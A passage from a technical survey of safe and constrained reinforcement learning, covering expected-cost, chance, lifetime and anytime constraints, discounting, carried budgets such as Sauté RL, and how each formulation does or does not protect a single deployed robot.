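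However, Chong and colleagues acknowledge that these updated limits can be unreasonable. In one of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a very small chance of winning a lottery. If they don't win and live modestly, they are broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, they could squander everything after a win and be broke all the time, and the overall figure would still be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 20.8%. The limit gives no protection after a win because a win is so unlikely.

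Haviv preferred sample-path constraints, which don't have this problem. A policy can meet such a constraint at the start only if it also meets it from every state it reaches. But no policy can meet the sample-path limit in his example, because half of all runs enter the region where 20% of steps are bad. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only the harm that depends on the agent's decisions. The agent would then ignore the unavoidable region and choose the $20. This makes the problem solvable, but it raises the overall average to 0.15. A designer who needs that average to stay within 0.125 has to keep the original limit on the expected average, under which the agent takes the $10.

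The choice depends on whether the operator runs many agents or only one. If an operator runs many agents and half of them go to R, the runs without violations in R offset the violations in L, and the operator's total stays within the limit. If there is only one agent and it goes to L, no runs in R offset its violations, and the people around it experience a violation at every step. A designer who wants to protect those people needs a limit that applies within L.

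Limiting the spread of outcomes doesn't solve the problem, although a limit on variance would reject policy D, whose variance is about 10,000 times that of policy A. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example where such a limit rewards an agent for doing damage. The agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. If it then always incurs 10 more, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is lower than that, the agent can comply by incurring 20 in the second stage whenever it incurred 0 in the first. The variance is then zero because the total is always 20, but the lucky outcome is worse by 10 and the other is unchanged. The paper's remedy is to include the remaining risk allowance in the state.

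### Rewards that compound

Rewards in a single run can also differ from their average over many runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a sequence of rewards ergodic if its average over time in one run equals its average over many runs at one moment. The earlier uses of the word described how an agent moves between states. The two meanings are related, because the two averages agree in the long run if a policy on finitely many states has a single recurrent class and doesn't get stuck in a fixed cycle.

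A coin game shows how an expected value can differ from what a single run experiences. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, because 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After two rounds, only one player in four is ahead. After 1,000 rounds, only about one in 7,000 is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes keep the average growing.

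*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learned to choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. The policy it learned does very well on average but ruins most of the players who follow it. After 100,000 training episodes, in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. Over a million runs, the mean was about 48,000.

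The researchers then trained PPO again, using the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. The median player now finished with 5,645. The best strategy under this reward, given by the Kelly criterion, is to stake 25% of one's wealth each time, which would leave the median player with about 49,800. The algorithm still maximizes an expected value, but of a quantity whose average over players matches its average over time. *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) presents an algorithm that doesn't require finding a suitable transformation, such as the logarithm, first. It maximizes a weighted combination of the usual expected reward and an estimate of a single run's growth rate. According to the 2026 paper, researchers have so far applied such methods only to relatively simple tasks.

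Baumann and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that average-reward methods don't solve the coin game, because they still take an expected value. In another of the paper's examples, the mistake comes from judging the routes by a single trip rather than from using an expected value. A delivery robot can take a direct route in 10 steps, with a 1% risk of destruction, or a safe route in 20. Each delivery earns 100 points minus one per step. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. Over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the direct route has an expected total of about 8,900 points and the safe route 40,000, so maximizing expected reward over the whole lifetime would lead to the right choice.

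Costs of 0 or 1 can't grow like the wealth in the coin game. With finitely many states and a stationary policy, the long-run average cost can differ between runs only if they enter different recurrent classes, as under policy D. A sample-path constraint helps with these differences, but taking logarithms wouldn't.

### When an expectation is the right measure

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) explains the choice with a file-hosting service. Each user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, a sensible measure for the company because it determines how much data the server delivers. No user gets that speed, and a user downloading a file cares about the chance of a fast connection.

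An operator with many independent agents is in the same position as the company. With 10,000 robots under policy A, the expected total is 10,000 violations over their lifetimes, and the actual total will usually be within a few hundred of that. The expected cost is then a good basis for a repair budget or an insurance premium, provided that violations cause damage that money can repair.

Under Policy D, the fleet must be much larger before the total number of violations is likely to be close to its expected value. Among 10,000 robots drawing independently, the expected number with the fault is one, but there is a 36.8% chance that none has it and a 26.4% chance that two or more do. So the fleet's total could easily be 0 or 20,000 violations rather than the expected 10,000. With a million robots, about 100 would have the fault, and the total would usually be within 20% of its expected value.

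This assumes that the robots fail independently. If policy D's fault lies in a design that they share, either all of them fail or none do. A fleet of a million then has a 99.99% chance of no violations and a 0.01% chance of ten billion, and adding robots doesn't bring the number of violations per robot any closer to its expected value.

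## From a cost budget to the probability of a lifetime without violations

An operator with a single agent may want to know how likely it is to finish its deployment without any violation. Expected cost doesn't answer that question, because policies A and D have the same expected cost but a 63.2% and a 0.01% chance of at least one violation. A lifetime chance constraint limits this probability directly. For a lifetime of L steps and a tolerated risk δ, it requires

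P(c_t = 1 for at least one t from 0 to L−1) ≤ δ

If δ is 0.01, only policy D meets the constraint, because B and C are certain to have at least one violation. The constraint depends only on whether any violation occurs, so a faulty agent's 10,000 violations under policy D count the same as one.

### The risk of a step and the risk of a lifetime

Paternain and colleagues define safety as the probability of staying in a safe set for the whole run. They contrast this with a weaker definition from earlier work, which limits the risk at each step separately.

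A limit on each step's risk, like a limit per episode, barely constrains the lifetime risk. With a risk of 1% at each of 10,000 steps, the lifetime risk is 1% if a single random draw determines whether all steps are violations or none are, and practically 100% if the steps are independent. A lifetime limit of 1%, however, keeps the risk at every step at or below 1%.

### Why the lifetime needs a stated length

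Risk builds up over steps as it does over episodes. If random disturbances create a risk of violation of at least one in a million at every step, whatever the agent does, the total risk is at least about 1.0% over 10,000 steps, 63.2% over a million and 99.995% over ten million, and the probability of staying safe forever is zero. That probability is also zero when some steps are free of risk, as long as the chance of a violation within the next thousand steps is at least some fixed positive number from every state.

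*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) works out when permanent safety is possible in a system with finitely many states. Some states may form a surely safe set, from which a suitable policy avoids violations forever with probability one. An agent that keeps returning to a state outside this set risks a violation each time, so every run eventually reaches either the surely safe set or a violation. The probability of permanent safety therefore equals the probability of reaching the surely safe set before a violation, and it is zero if that set is empty.

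One of their test systems resembles a cart on a track. A controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep its position and speed within limits despite random pushes. These follow a normal distribution cut off at one standard deviation, and the controller can push twice as hard as the largest of them, so a surely safe set exists. Without the cut-off, a single push of just over 30 standard deviations could take the cart from rest past its speed limit, and the surely safe set would be empty. The probability of permanent safety would then be zero, although such a push would practically never occur in 10,000 steps.

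### From expected violations to a lifetime risk

Write N for the number of violations in a lifetime. A lifetime with any violation has N of at least 1, and every other lifetime has N = 0. Averaging over lifetimes gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

The union bound applies to steps as it does to episodes, so an undiscounted budget of δ expected violations over the lifetime guarantees a lifetime risk of at most δ. For a risk of at most 1%, the budget is 0.01 expected violations in 10,000 steps, a hundredth of what the designer in the running example tolerates.

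Paternain and colleagues' first theorem expresses the same limit as an average. The expected share of safe steps must be at least 1 − δ/L, so in this case at most one step in a million may be unsafe on average. Requiring only a share of 1 − δ would allow 100 expected violations per lifetime.

The bound is nearly exact for rare, independent violations and very loose for violations that cluster.

| Policy | Expected violations in 10,000 steps | Actual lifetime risk |
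|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of one in a million at each step | 0.01 | 0.995% |
| One 10-step jam in 1% of lifetimes | 0.1 | 1% |
| Policy A | 1 | 63.2% |
| Policy D | 1 | 0.01% |

A designer can avoid this looseness by counting only the first violation in each lifetime. N is then always 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the lifetime risk. Geibel and Wysotzki treated error states this way, and the method suits violations that can happen only once, such as a wreck. For violations that can recur, the state has to record whether one has already happened.

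### How discounting weakens the guarantee

Discounting makes the conversion far more demanding. Paternain and colleagues' second theorem covers all steps up to a chosen step T. Each violation up to that step has a weight of at least γ^T, so

γ^T × E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]

If the discounted sum on the right is at most δγ^T, the expected number of violations up to step T is at most δ, and so is the risk. This is the loosest limit that works for every policy, because an agent that takes no risk before step T and then violates with probability δ reaches it exactly. A higher limit would let that agent violate with a probability above δ.

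| γ | Limit on the discounted sum that guarantees a 1% risk over 10,000 steps | Last step for which a budget of 0.01 guarantees a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 × 10^−46 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 4.5 × 10^−7 | 2,301 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0037 | 23,024 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0090 | 230,257 |

The discounted budget in the running example, 0.01 at γ = 0.99, thus guarantees a risk of at most 10% only up to step 229. After step 458 it guarantees nothing, because the bound on the risk exceeds 100%.

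The designer could tighten the budget to 2 × 10^−46, but no test could confirm that an agent meets it, because even a 10^−45 probability of a violation at step 0 would exceed it. Few real systems could meet this budget either. A robot with an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk at each step has a discounted sum of 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, although its lifetime risk is just under 1%.

At γ = 0.9999, the same robot's discounted sum is 0.01, which exceeds the limit of 0.0037. At γ = 0.99999 the sum rises to 0.1, mostly because it counts violations that would occur after the deployment has ended. For a robot with a constant risk per step, 0.9999 is close to the best choice of γ, but even then the risk per step must be below 0.37 in a million, whereas one in a million would be enough without discounting.

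### How much reward the conversion gives up

The converted budget rules out some policies that would meet the lifetime chance constraint, including policy D. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the reward lost in this way. Write R_chance for the best reward under the chance constraint and R_budget for the best reward under the undiscounted converted budget, both over steps 0 to T. Then

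R_budget ≤ R_chance ≤ R_budget + λδT/(T+1)

Here λ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer lowers the required share of safe steps. The proof compares two limits on the expected share of unsafe steps. A policy that meets the chance constraint keeps this share at or below δ, because at most a fraction δ of runs contain any unsafe step. The converted budget limits the share to δ/(T+1). The limits differ by δT/(T+1), and the extra reward is at most λ times that difference. The theorem assumes that whatever represents the agent's policy, such as a neural network, can express every possible policy. If δ is zero, the two constraints are equivalent.

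The robot that handles parcels either quickly or carefully shows where the lost reward comes from. The penalty was 20 per violation, so λ = 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 for a lifetime of 10,000 steps. With δ = 0.01, the theorem limits the lost reward to about 2,000, while handling every parcel carefully earns 6,000.

The actual loss is much smaller. The converted budget allows an average of half a quick step per lifetime, which adds 0.2 to the reward. Under the chance constraint, the robot can take the same risk at its first step, which leads to a violation in 1% of lifetimes. The constraint no longer limits the robot after that violation, so it handles every later parcel quickly. This adds 40.2 to the reward on average. Almost all of the gain comes after the first violation, in lifetimes that each contain about 200 more. If the robot doesn't remember past violations, the chance constraint adds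 only about 0.001 more reward than the converted budget.

For recoverable violations, the converted budget therefore gives some protection in return for the lost reward. If the first violation destroys the robot and the model counts it once, the expected number of violations equals the probability of a violation, so the conversion loses no reward.

The weights on safety constraints also show which hazards restrict an agent most. Paternain and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among five obstacles, with a safety target of 99.9% for each obstacle. Their algorithm increases an obstacle's weight as long as the agent misses the target for that obstacle. The final weights ranged from 1.128 for an obstacle that was easy to go around to 2.835 for one close to the goal. The agent missed the safety target when all five obstacles had the lowest weight, and it was safe but earned less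 reward when they all had the highest.

### Training directly on the probability

Chen and colleagues also developed a way to train an agent directly on the chance constraint. This is difficult because a run counts as safe only if every step is safe, so the safety signal doesn't separate into one number per step as a sum of costs does. Their first method learns about safety only from runs without a violation, and it gives every action in such a run the same credit. Their second method adds an estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step onwards, so it can also learn from failed runs, up to the first violation.

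They compared the second method with an agent that had no safety constraint and one that had a limit on cumulative cost. In the Lunar Lander task, a spacecraft has to land while keeping its speed below a threshold throughout, and safety is measured as the share of landings that stay below it. The other two tasks come from the Safety Gym benchmark, where a simulated robot has to get past hazards to reach a goal.

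| Task | Safety without a constraint | Safety with a cumulative limit | Safety with the chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| PointGoal1 | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| CarGoal1 | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |

In Lunar Lander, the chance constraint barely reduced the reward. In CarGoal1, the average reward was 14.6 with the chance constraint, 7.9 with the cumulative limit and 17.7 without either. In PointGoal1, both constrained agents received less than half the reward of the unconstrained one, and the difference between the two constrained agents was small compared with the variation in the results.

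In Lunar Lander, the researchers set a safety level of 95% for both constraints. It isn't clear whether the cumulative method had to keep 95% of steps safe or the 99.995% that the conversion requires over 1,000 steps. If it was 95%, the comparison partly reflects the cumulative method's looser limit. A separate navigation experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers varied the weight on safety in both formulations and compared policies with similar measured safety. Among those policies, the ones trained with the chance constraint generally earned a higher reward.

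The convergence theorem guarantees the required safety for the average of all policies tried during training, so a designer who deploys the last policy still has to check its safety separately. The safety target also applies to a single run. A 95.3% chance of safety per landing gives only a 62% chance that ten independent landings are all safe.

### A correction for discounted training, and its use on robots

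Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on the probability of a lifetime without violations tended to stall learning on their robots, possibly because the safety signal was too sparse. They used a cumulative cost instead, and discounting it gave better results in practice. They also calculated how much this weakens the guarantee.

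Their sum ends at step T, so violations after the deployment don't count. They start from the undiscounted allowance of δ/(T+1) violations per step and discount both the cost and the allowance:

E[c_0 + γc_1 + … + γ^T c_T] ≤ (δ/(T+1)) × (1 + γ + … + γ^T)

By the same reasoning as before, this guarantees a risk of at most δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over all steps from 0 to T. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the guarantee is exactly δ. With discounting, Mestres and colleagues prove that the excess, δ(κ − 1), is at most

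δT(1−γ)/(2γ^T)

For a fixed T, the excess therefore shrinks in proportion to δT(1−γ) as γ approaches 1. It is small only if the deployment is short compared with the effective horizon. For a lifetime of 10,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the bound on the risk is 1.05% at γ = 0.99999 and 1.72% at γ = 0.9999, and it exceeds 100% at γ = 0.999.

A designer who needs the full guarantee can reduce the allowance per step from δ/(T+1) to

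δγ^T(1−γ)/(1−γ^(T+1))

Multiplying this by the discounted number of steps gives a total budget of δγ^T, the same limit as in Paternain and colleagues' theorem. The only difference is that the sum stops at step T.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its height and posture, and a small drone to fly between targets without hitting obstacles. Their algorithm starts from an ordinary PPO update. If the update is expected to break the safety constraint, based on the estimated cost, the algorithm replaces it with the closest update that isn't.

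In simulation, the new method produced far fewer episodes with violations than PPO alone. In the squatting task, it was also safer than two standard methods for constrained learning. PPO with a penalty for violations did about as well, but only with the right penalty. The trained policies worked on the physical humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

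These tests don't verify the probability guarantee. The humanoid episodes lasted 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, so the formula above gives a guaranteed risk limit of δκ = 3.0. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the limit is 115. A probability can't exceed 1, so neither limit constrains the risk. The training algorithm also estimates cost from segments of only 24 or 32 steps and counts any later cost as zero, so it can miss harm that an action causes after the segment ends. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the assumptions of their theorems and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. They report successful demonstrations on the physical robots but no violation rates.

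### Permanent safety as a long-run average

An average-cost limit can also express a probability of failure, without a discount factor. The expected long-run average cost equals the probability of ever failing if the model treats the first violation as permanent and assigns a cost of 1 to every later step, as in the earlier example of an agent that must avoid forbidden states. A run that fails at step 3,000, for instance, has an average cost of 0.7 after 10,000 steps and 0.997 after a million, approaching 1.

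Omidi and colleagues build their method on this equivalence, using rewards instead of costs. The agent receives 1 per step until its first violation and nothing afterwards, so the best long-run average reward from each state is the highest achievable probability of permanent safety. They use a linear program to compute this probability for all states at once, which also identifies the states that are surely safe.

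They tested the method on two simulated systems, the cart described earlier and a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. They divided the cart's possible positions and speeds into a grid of 161 × 161 states, and the pendulum's into 201 × 201. They estimated the transition probabilities by simulating 100 random outcomes for each state-action pair. For comparison they used a discounted method, whose safe set changed with the discount rate. The average-reward method's safe set matched the one the comparison method produced without discounting. The linear program's running time also grew much more slowly with the number of states than the comparison method's did.

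For the pendulum, the set of states with at least a 40% chance of permanent safety was almost twice as large as the surely safe set, but for the cart it was only slightly larger.

The tests compare safe sets and running times on the grid, so they don't show how often the resulting controllers would fail in the original continuous systems. The grid itself introduces errors. For example, a cart moving at less than about 0.19 units of distance per unit of time never changes its position in the model, because it covers less than half a grid space in one step. A sample of 100 outcomes works well for these disturbances, since the cut-off makes the strongest push in each direction occur about 16% of the time. If a dangerous push had a 1% chance, the sample would miss it 37% of the time, and the model would then treat it as impossible. Omidi and colleagues leave choosing the best-performing safe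 policy to future work.

For a single deployment, the main limitation of the long-run average is that it counts failures at any time in the future. In this model, a robot with an unavoidable failure risk of one in a million per step has the same average, 1, as a robot with a risk of 1% per step. Over 10,000 steps, the first has a 1% risk of failure, while the second is almost certain to fail.

A designer can correct this by adding a clock to the state. If the run reaches step 10,000 without a violation, the model moves it to a permanent state with no cost. The long-run average then equals the lifetime risk. The clock multiplies the number of states by the length of the lifetime, so the cart's 25,921 grid states become about 259 million. If the model is known, the designer can instead work backwards from the last step and calculate the lowest achievable probability of a violation in the remaining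 time for each state.

With or without a clock, the model is built so that the process can never leave the failed state. The learning guarantees for weakly communicating processes therefore don't apply to this model, even if the real system could recover from every violation.

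## Budgets that the agent carries through its whole life

An operator who can repair a few scraped shelves but not hundreds may prefer to cap the number of violations in each run rather than use a lifetime chance constraint. An agent can stay within this cap if its state includes the remaining budget.

### Three violations in 10,000 steps

Suppose the designer allows at most three violations in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Policy A has one on average, but it has four or more in 1.9% of lifetimes, because it takes the same risk at every step however many violations have already occurred. The designer can prevent this by adding a counter to the state. The counter starts at three and drops by one with each violation. When it reaches zero, the robot switches to a harmless fallback, such as parking in its bay until the deployment ends.

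| Violations in 10,000 steps | Policy A | Policy A with a fallback after the third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 0 |

The robot parks in 8.0% of lifetimes, with an average of about 2,900 steps left. If it earns nothing while parked, the cap reduces its expected reward by about 2.3%. The expected number of violations falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.977.

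The cap also need not lower the average reward. In the earlier parcel example, quick handling earns 0.4 more per step than careful handling and has a 2% risk of a violation. A robot with the counter can work quickly until its third violation and carefully from then on. It takes 150 quick steps on average, which add 60 to its reward. A robot with a limit of three *expected* violations can gain the same 60 by working quickly in 1.5% of all steps, but it then exceeds three violations in 35% of lifetimes.

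### Why the later plan agrees with the first

Under a limit on expected cost, the plan made at the start may no longer be the best later. Haviv raised this objection, and Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*. A cap on each run's cost removes this problem, because the current state and the remaining budget determine which futures are still acceptable.

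In the earlier coin-toss example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each violation in region L and nothing in region R. With a cap of 5,000 violations per lifetime, it plans before the toss to commit 5,000 if it arrives in L. If it replans after 3,000 violations, the old and new plans both allow 2,000 more. Once the budget is part of the state, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem, and standard planning methods apply.

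However, agreement between plans doesn't protect anyone by itself. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) also achieves this agreement for limits on expected cost. Expected cost depends on every branch, so the running total isn't enough, and the agent chooses a budget for each possible next state as part of its action. The cost of the step plus the probability-weighted average of these budgets must stay within the current budget. With an expected budget of 5,000 before the coin toss, the agent can assign 10,000 to L and nothing to R. Like the updated limits of Chong and colleagues, these budgets keep the agent to its original plan but still allow a violation at every step in L.

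### The update rule of Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a general learning method around a carried budget. The name is short for "safety augmented". Their theory covers a discounted sum of costs. If b_t is the remaining budget at step t and d is the original one, the update rule is

b_0 = d

b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t)/γ

This is the earlier formula for an unspent discounted budget, except that it subtracts the cost the agent actually incurred instead of the expected cost. A violation at step t has a weight of γ^t in the discounted sum, so an agent that tracked the original budget would need to know t to work out how much it had spent. Dividing by γ at each step rescales the balance so that a violation at the current step always has a weight of 1, and the same rule works at every step. Wachi and colleagues show in their survey that if costs can't be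 negative, the total stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than the balance at that moment.

Dividing by γ also makes an unspent balance grow. Without discounting, the rule becomes b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t, so the balance never grows. If costs are 0 or 1, the balance is the counter from the three-violation example. Sootla and colleagues removed the discount on safety costs in all their experiments with Sauté RL. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which applies carried budgets to agents that learn from recorded data, keeps the division by γ.

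Sauté RL enforces the budget through the reward rather than by forbidding actions. The agent receives its ordinary reward while the remaining budget is at or above zero, and an infinite penalty at every step once it is negative. Any chance of exceeding the budget makes a policy's expected result infinitely bad, so if some policy has a finite expected result, the best policy stays within budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be a finite number n, but Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable result approaches the one for an infinite penalty as n grows.

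With a finite penalty, small risks can still be worth taking. Suppose the robot has used up its three violations and can either park for no reward or work for a reward of 1 per step, with a one in 10,000 risk of another violation. If n is 200, the robot goes back to work for roughly the last 50 steps, because a violation would then incur too few penalties for the risk to outweigh the reward. To prevent this, n must be above 10,000, and the designer must also penalize a negative balance after the final step. But very large penalties can disrupt learning. In a double-pendulum balancing task, Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying runs, while values of 10,000 and 100,000 added more, which they attribute to numerical problems.

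Because the method changes only the environment, Sootla and colleagues could combine it with five existing learning algorithms. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, the three combinations they compared most closely stayed within budget in every test run, while standard methods that limit expected cost sometimes exceeded it. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté RL runs also went over budget. The tests can't confirm safety with probability one, because the researchers usually tested each trained policy in 100 runs, and a policy with a 3% chance of exceeding the budget in each run would stay within it in all 100 about 5% of the time.

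The double pendulum results show why the agent needs to know how much of its budget remains. Standard methods favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so their average cost was acceptable but some runs exceeded the budget. When the researchers kept Sauté RL's penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent, it became too cautious, left part of the budget unused and did worse at the task. They also trained a policy on starting budgets between 5 and 100, which would let an operator change the budget without retraining. As the researchers acknowledge, the method doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding its budget during training, so it offers little protection to an agent that has to learn during its only deployment.

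### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a constraint that must hold at every moment of the run:

P(c_0 + c_1 + … + c_t ≤ d for every t from 0 to L−1) = 1

If costs can't be negative, checking the total at the end is enough. The words "for every t" matter when an agent can earn back some of its budget. McMahan and Zhu use the example of a car, where fuel use is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget and refuelling is a negative cost. With a 50-litre tank, a driver can use 40 litres, add 30 and use another 35, for a final total of 45. If the filling station is at the end of the trip, the final total is the same, but the car runs out of fuel on the way.

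McMahan and Zhu turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one in four steps:

1. Start with the initial state and a total cost of zero.
2. For each combination of state and total, keep only the actions that can't exceed the budget at the next step, whatever happens.
3. Add every combination that these actions can lead to, and continue until the end of the run.
4. Solve the resulting problem backwards from the last step, treating any combination with no remaining action as infinitely bad.

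The last step is necessary because an action can fit within the remaining budget and still lead to a state from which the agent can't avoid exceeding it. This can't happen if every state offers an action with zero cost. Unlike the optimal policies of Beutler and Ross, the best policy here never needs to randomize, but it does need to remember its total cost so far. Suppose the first step uses the whole budget half the time and none of it otherwise, whatever the agent does, and the second step offers a reward of 100 for an action that costs the whole budget. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward half the time, while an agent that doesn't remember must always refuse it.

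### How hard it is to find the best policy

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy for general costs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. In the equivalent decision problem, the agent sees one item at each step and takes or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost and the weight limit is the budget. With two limits, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. One limit can cap the weight while the other demands a minimum value, so any policy that meets both solves a knapsack problem.

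The difficulty comes from how many different totals the agent may have to remember. Fifteen items with unrelated weights can produce 2^15 = 32,768 totals, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem of this size. If costs are 0 or 1 and the budget is three, there are only four possible totals. The planner then considers at most four times as many combinations at each step, so the three-violation cap is easy to plan for.

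When costs vary finely, McMahan and Zhu round each one down to a multiple of ε/L, where ε is the overspending the designer tolerates and L is the number of steps. The recorded total is then at most ε below the true one. With a budget of 3, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, there are at most about 300,000 possible totals. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the budget, and it never exceeds the budget by more than ε. Planning takes polynomial time if no single cost is too large. In tests with 100 items, a similar approximation took about two seconds and let the total exceed the budget by up to 10%.

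A designer who can't let the agent exceed its budget d at all can plan with a budget of d − ε instead. This may sacrifice a lot of reward, because a slightly smaller budget can rule out an entire action. If costs are 0 or 1, lowering the budget from 3 to 2.9 reduces the number of allowed violations from three to two. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, though, the strict and approximate versions earned similar rewards.

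McMahan's 2025 paper extends polynomial-time approximation to expected-cost limits, chance constraints and combinations of different types. A designer could require that violations never exceed three and that the risk of any violation is at most 10%. The resulting policy earns at least the best reward possible under the exact limits, but it may exceed each limit by up to ε. This matters when the limit is a small probability, since a 1% risk limit with ε = 0.01 allows a risk of 2%. The number of constraints must also stay fixed, because the problem becomes NP-hard again if that number grows with the problem's size.

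A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. For a single constraint, the bound on the running time includes the seventh power of the number of steps, which is 10^28 for a 10,000-step lifetime. This is a worst-case bound, but the simple counter is still much faster for the three-violation cap.

### Renewed budgets and shared budgets

Over a lifetime of 100 episodes, a budget of three violations allows up to 300 in total if it renews at each reset, but only three if all episodes share it. Brantley and colleagues study learning under both arrangements. Their basic setting limits the expected cost of each episode, while in their knapsack setting the actual total over all K episodes must stay within budget with high probability.

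Brantley and colleagues' algorithm for the shared budget gives each episode an equal share, reduced by a safety margin to cover learning errors and bad luck. At the start of any episode, the agent can choose to sit it out, which uses none of the budget and earns no reward. The guarantee requires the whole budget to be larger than a bound on the total learning error, which grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes. With 100 episodes, √K alone is 10, so a budget of three is too small for the guarantee even before the bound's other factors are included. Brantley and colleagues accept that a car may occasionally run out of fuel while learning. For decisions that could injure someone, they suggest that the algorithm may need data collected in advance.

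McMahan and Zhu object that in knapsack settings the run may stop once the agent overspends, but the agent keeps the reward it earned. This can make overspending worthwhile. An operator who shuts the robot down at its fourth violation therefore sets a weaker rule than one who makes it park after the third.

### When no harmless fallback exists

A strict cap may be impossible to meet. If the remaining budget is 0.1 and every available action costs 0.5, the agent can't comply. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) identify this as the main difficulty in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, where they use the same update rule to turn a total budget into a limit on each step's cost. They assume that the agent has an emergency stop that always returns it to its starting state, but acknowledge that the stop can be expensive when it needs human help. In a single deployment, there may be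 nobody to provide that help.

Even a tiny unavoidable risk makes a strict cap impossible to guarantee. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million risk of a violation at every step, even when parked. The probability of four or more violations in 10,000 steps is then about four in ten billion. Few designers would worry about that, but no policy can keep to the cap with probability one, so the designer has to allow a small probability of exceeding it.

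A fallback also has to work from the state in which the agent needs it. Suppose the hydraulic seal from the earlier example starts to leak. Replacing it takes five steps, and it keeps leaking during all of them. The robot will have at least five violations, so a budget of three is already too small when the leak begins. A planner that accounts for how long seals last would replace the seal earlier.

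More generally, each state has a minimum budget that the agent needs to be able to comply. A robot with a new seal needs a budget of zero, if it can always replace the seal in time, and a robot with a leaking seal needs five. Yu and colleagues credit Castellano and colleagues with characterizing this minimum for processes that end and have costs of 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues' own average-cost algorithm also carries a tally in the state. *Beyond Hard Constraints* likewise identifies the combinations of state and remaining budget from which an agent can still comply.

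### Fatal failures and the last few steps

A cap of three violations does not protect a robot from a single fatal one. If the model counts a wreck as one violation, a robot with any budget left can take an action that is certain to destroy it. The designer could count a wreck as four violations, but the cap would then rule out every action with any chance of a wreck. If every useful action carries that risk, the robot has to stay parked. To allow some risk of a wreck but limit it, the designer needs a separate constraint on the probability of a wreck.

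The cap also gives the agent no reason to leave any budget unspent. Suppose that at any step the robot can take a shortcut that earns an extra 0.1 and always causes a violation. Occasionally an urgent order arrives, and filling it also causes one violation but earns an extra 10. The best policy saves its budget for urgent orders. If it still has three violations left with three steps to go, it takes the shortcut at every step, because unused budget has no value after the last one. This resembles the boundary effect in episodic problems, but it happens only once, and the remaining budget limits the harm to three violations.

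Spreading the budget over time doesn't necessarily help. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes limiting the cost of each action based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. In the simplest version, the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. This works for costs that come in small amounts, such as wear. But if each violation costs 1, the limit starts at 3/10,000 and doesn't reach 1 until three steps remain, so it would block the urgent orders and still allow the final shortcuts.

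A better remedy is to penalize the robot for each violation as well as capping the number. With a penalty of 0.2 per violation, the robot no longer gains from the shortcuts but still accepts the urgent orders.

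## Learning in one lifetime when some failures cannot be undone

An agent can stay within a carried budget only if it knows which actions might use it up, and a newly deployed agent often doesn't. If a mistake is permanent, the agent can't learn about it by trial and error without risking that mistake.

### Two identical buttons

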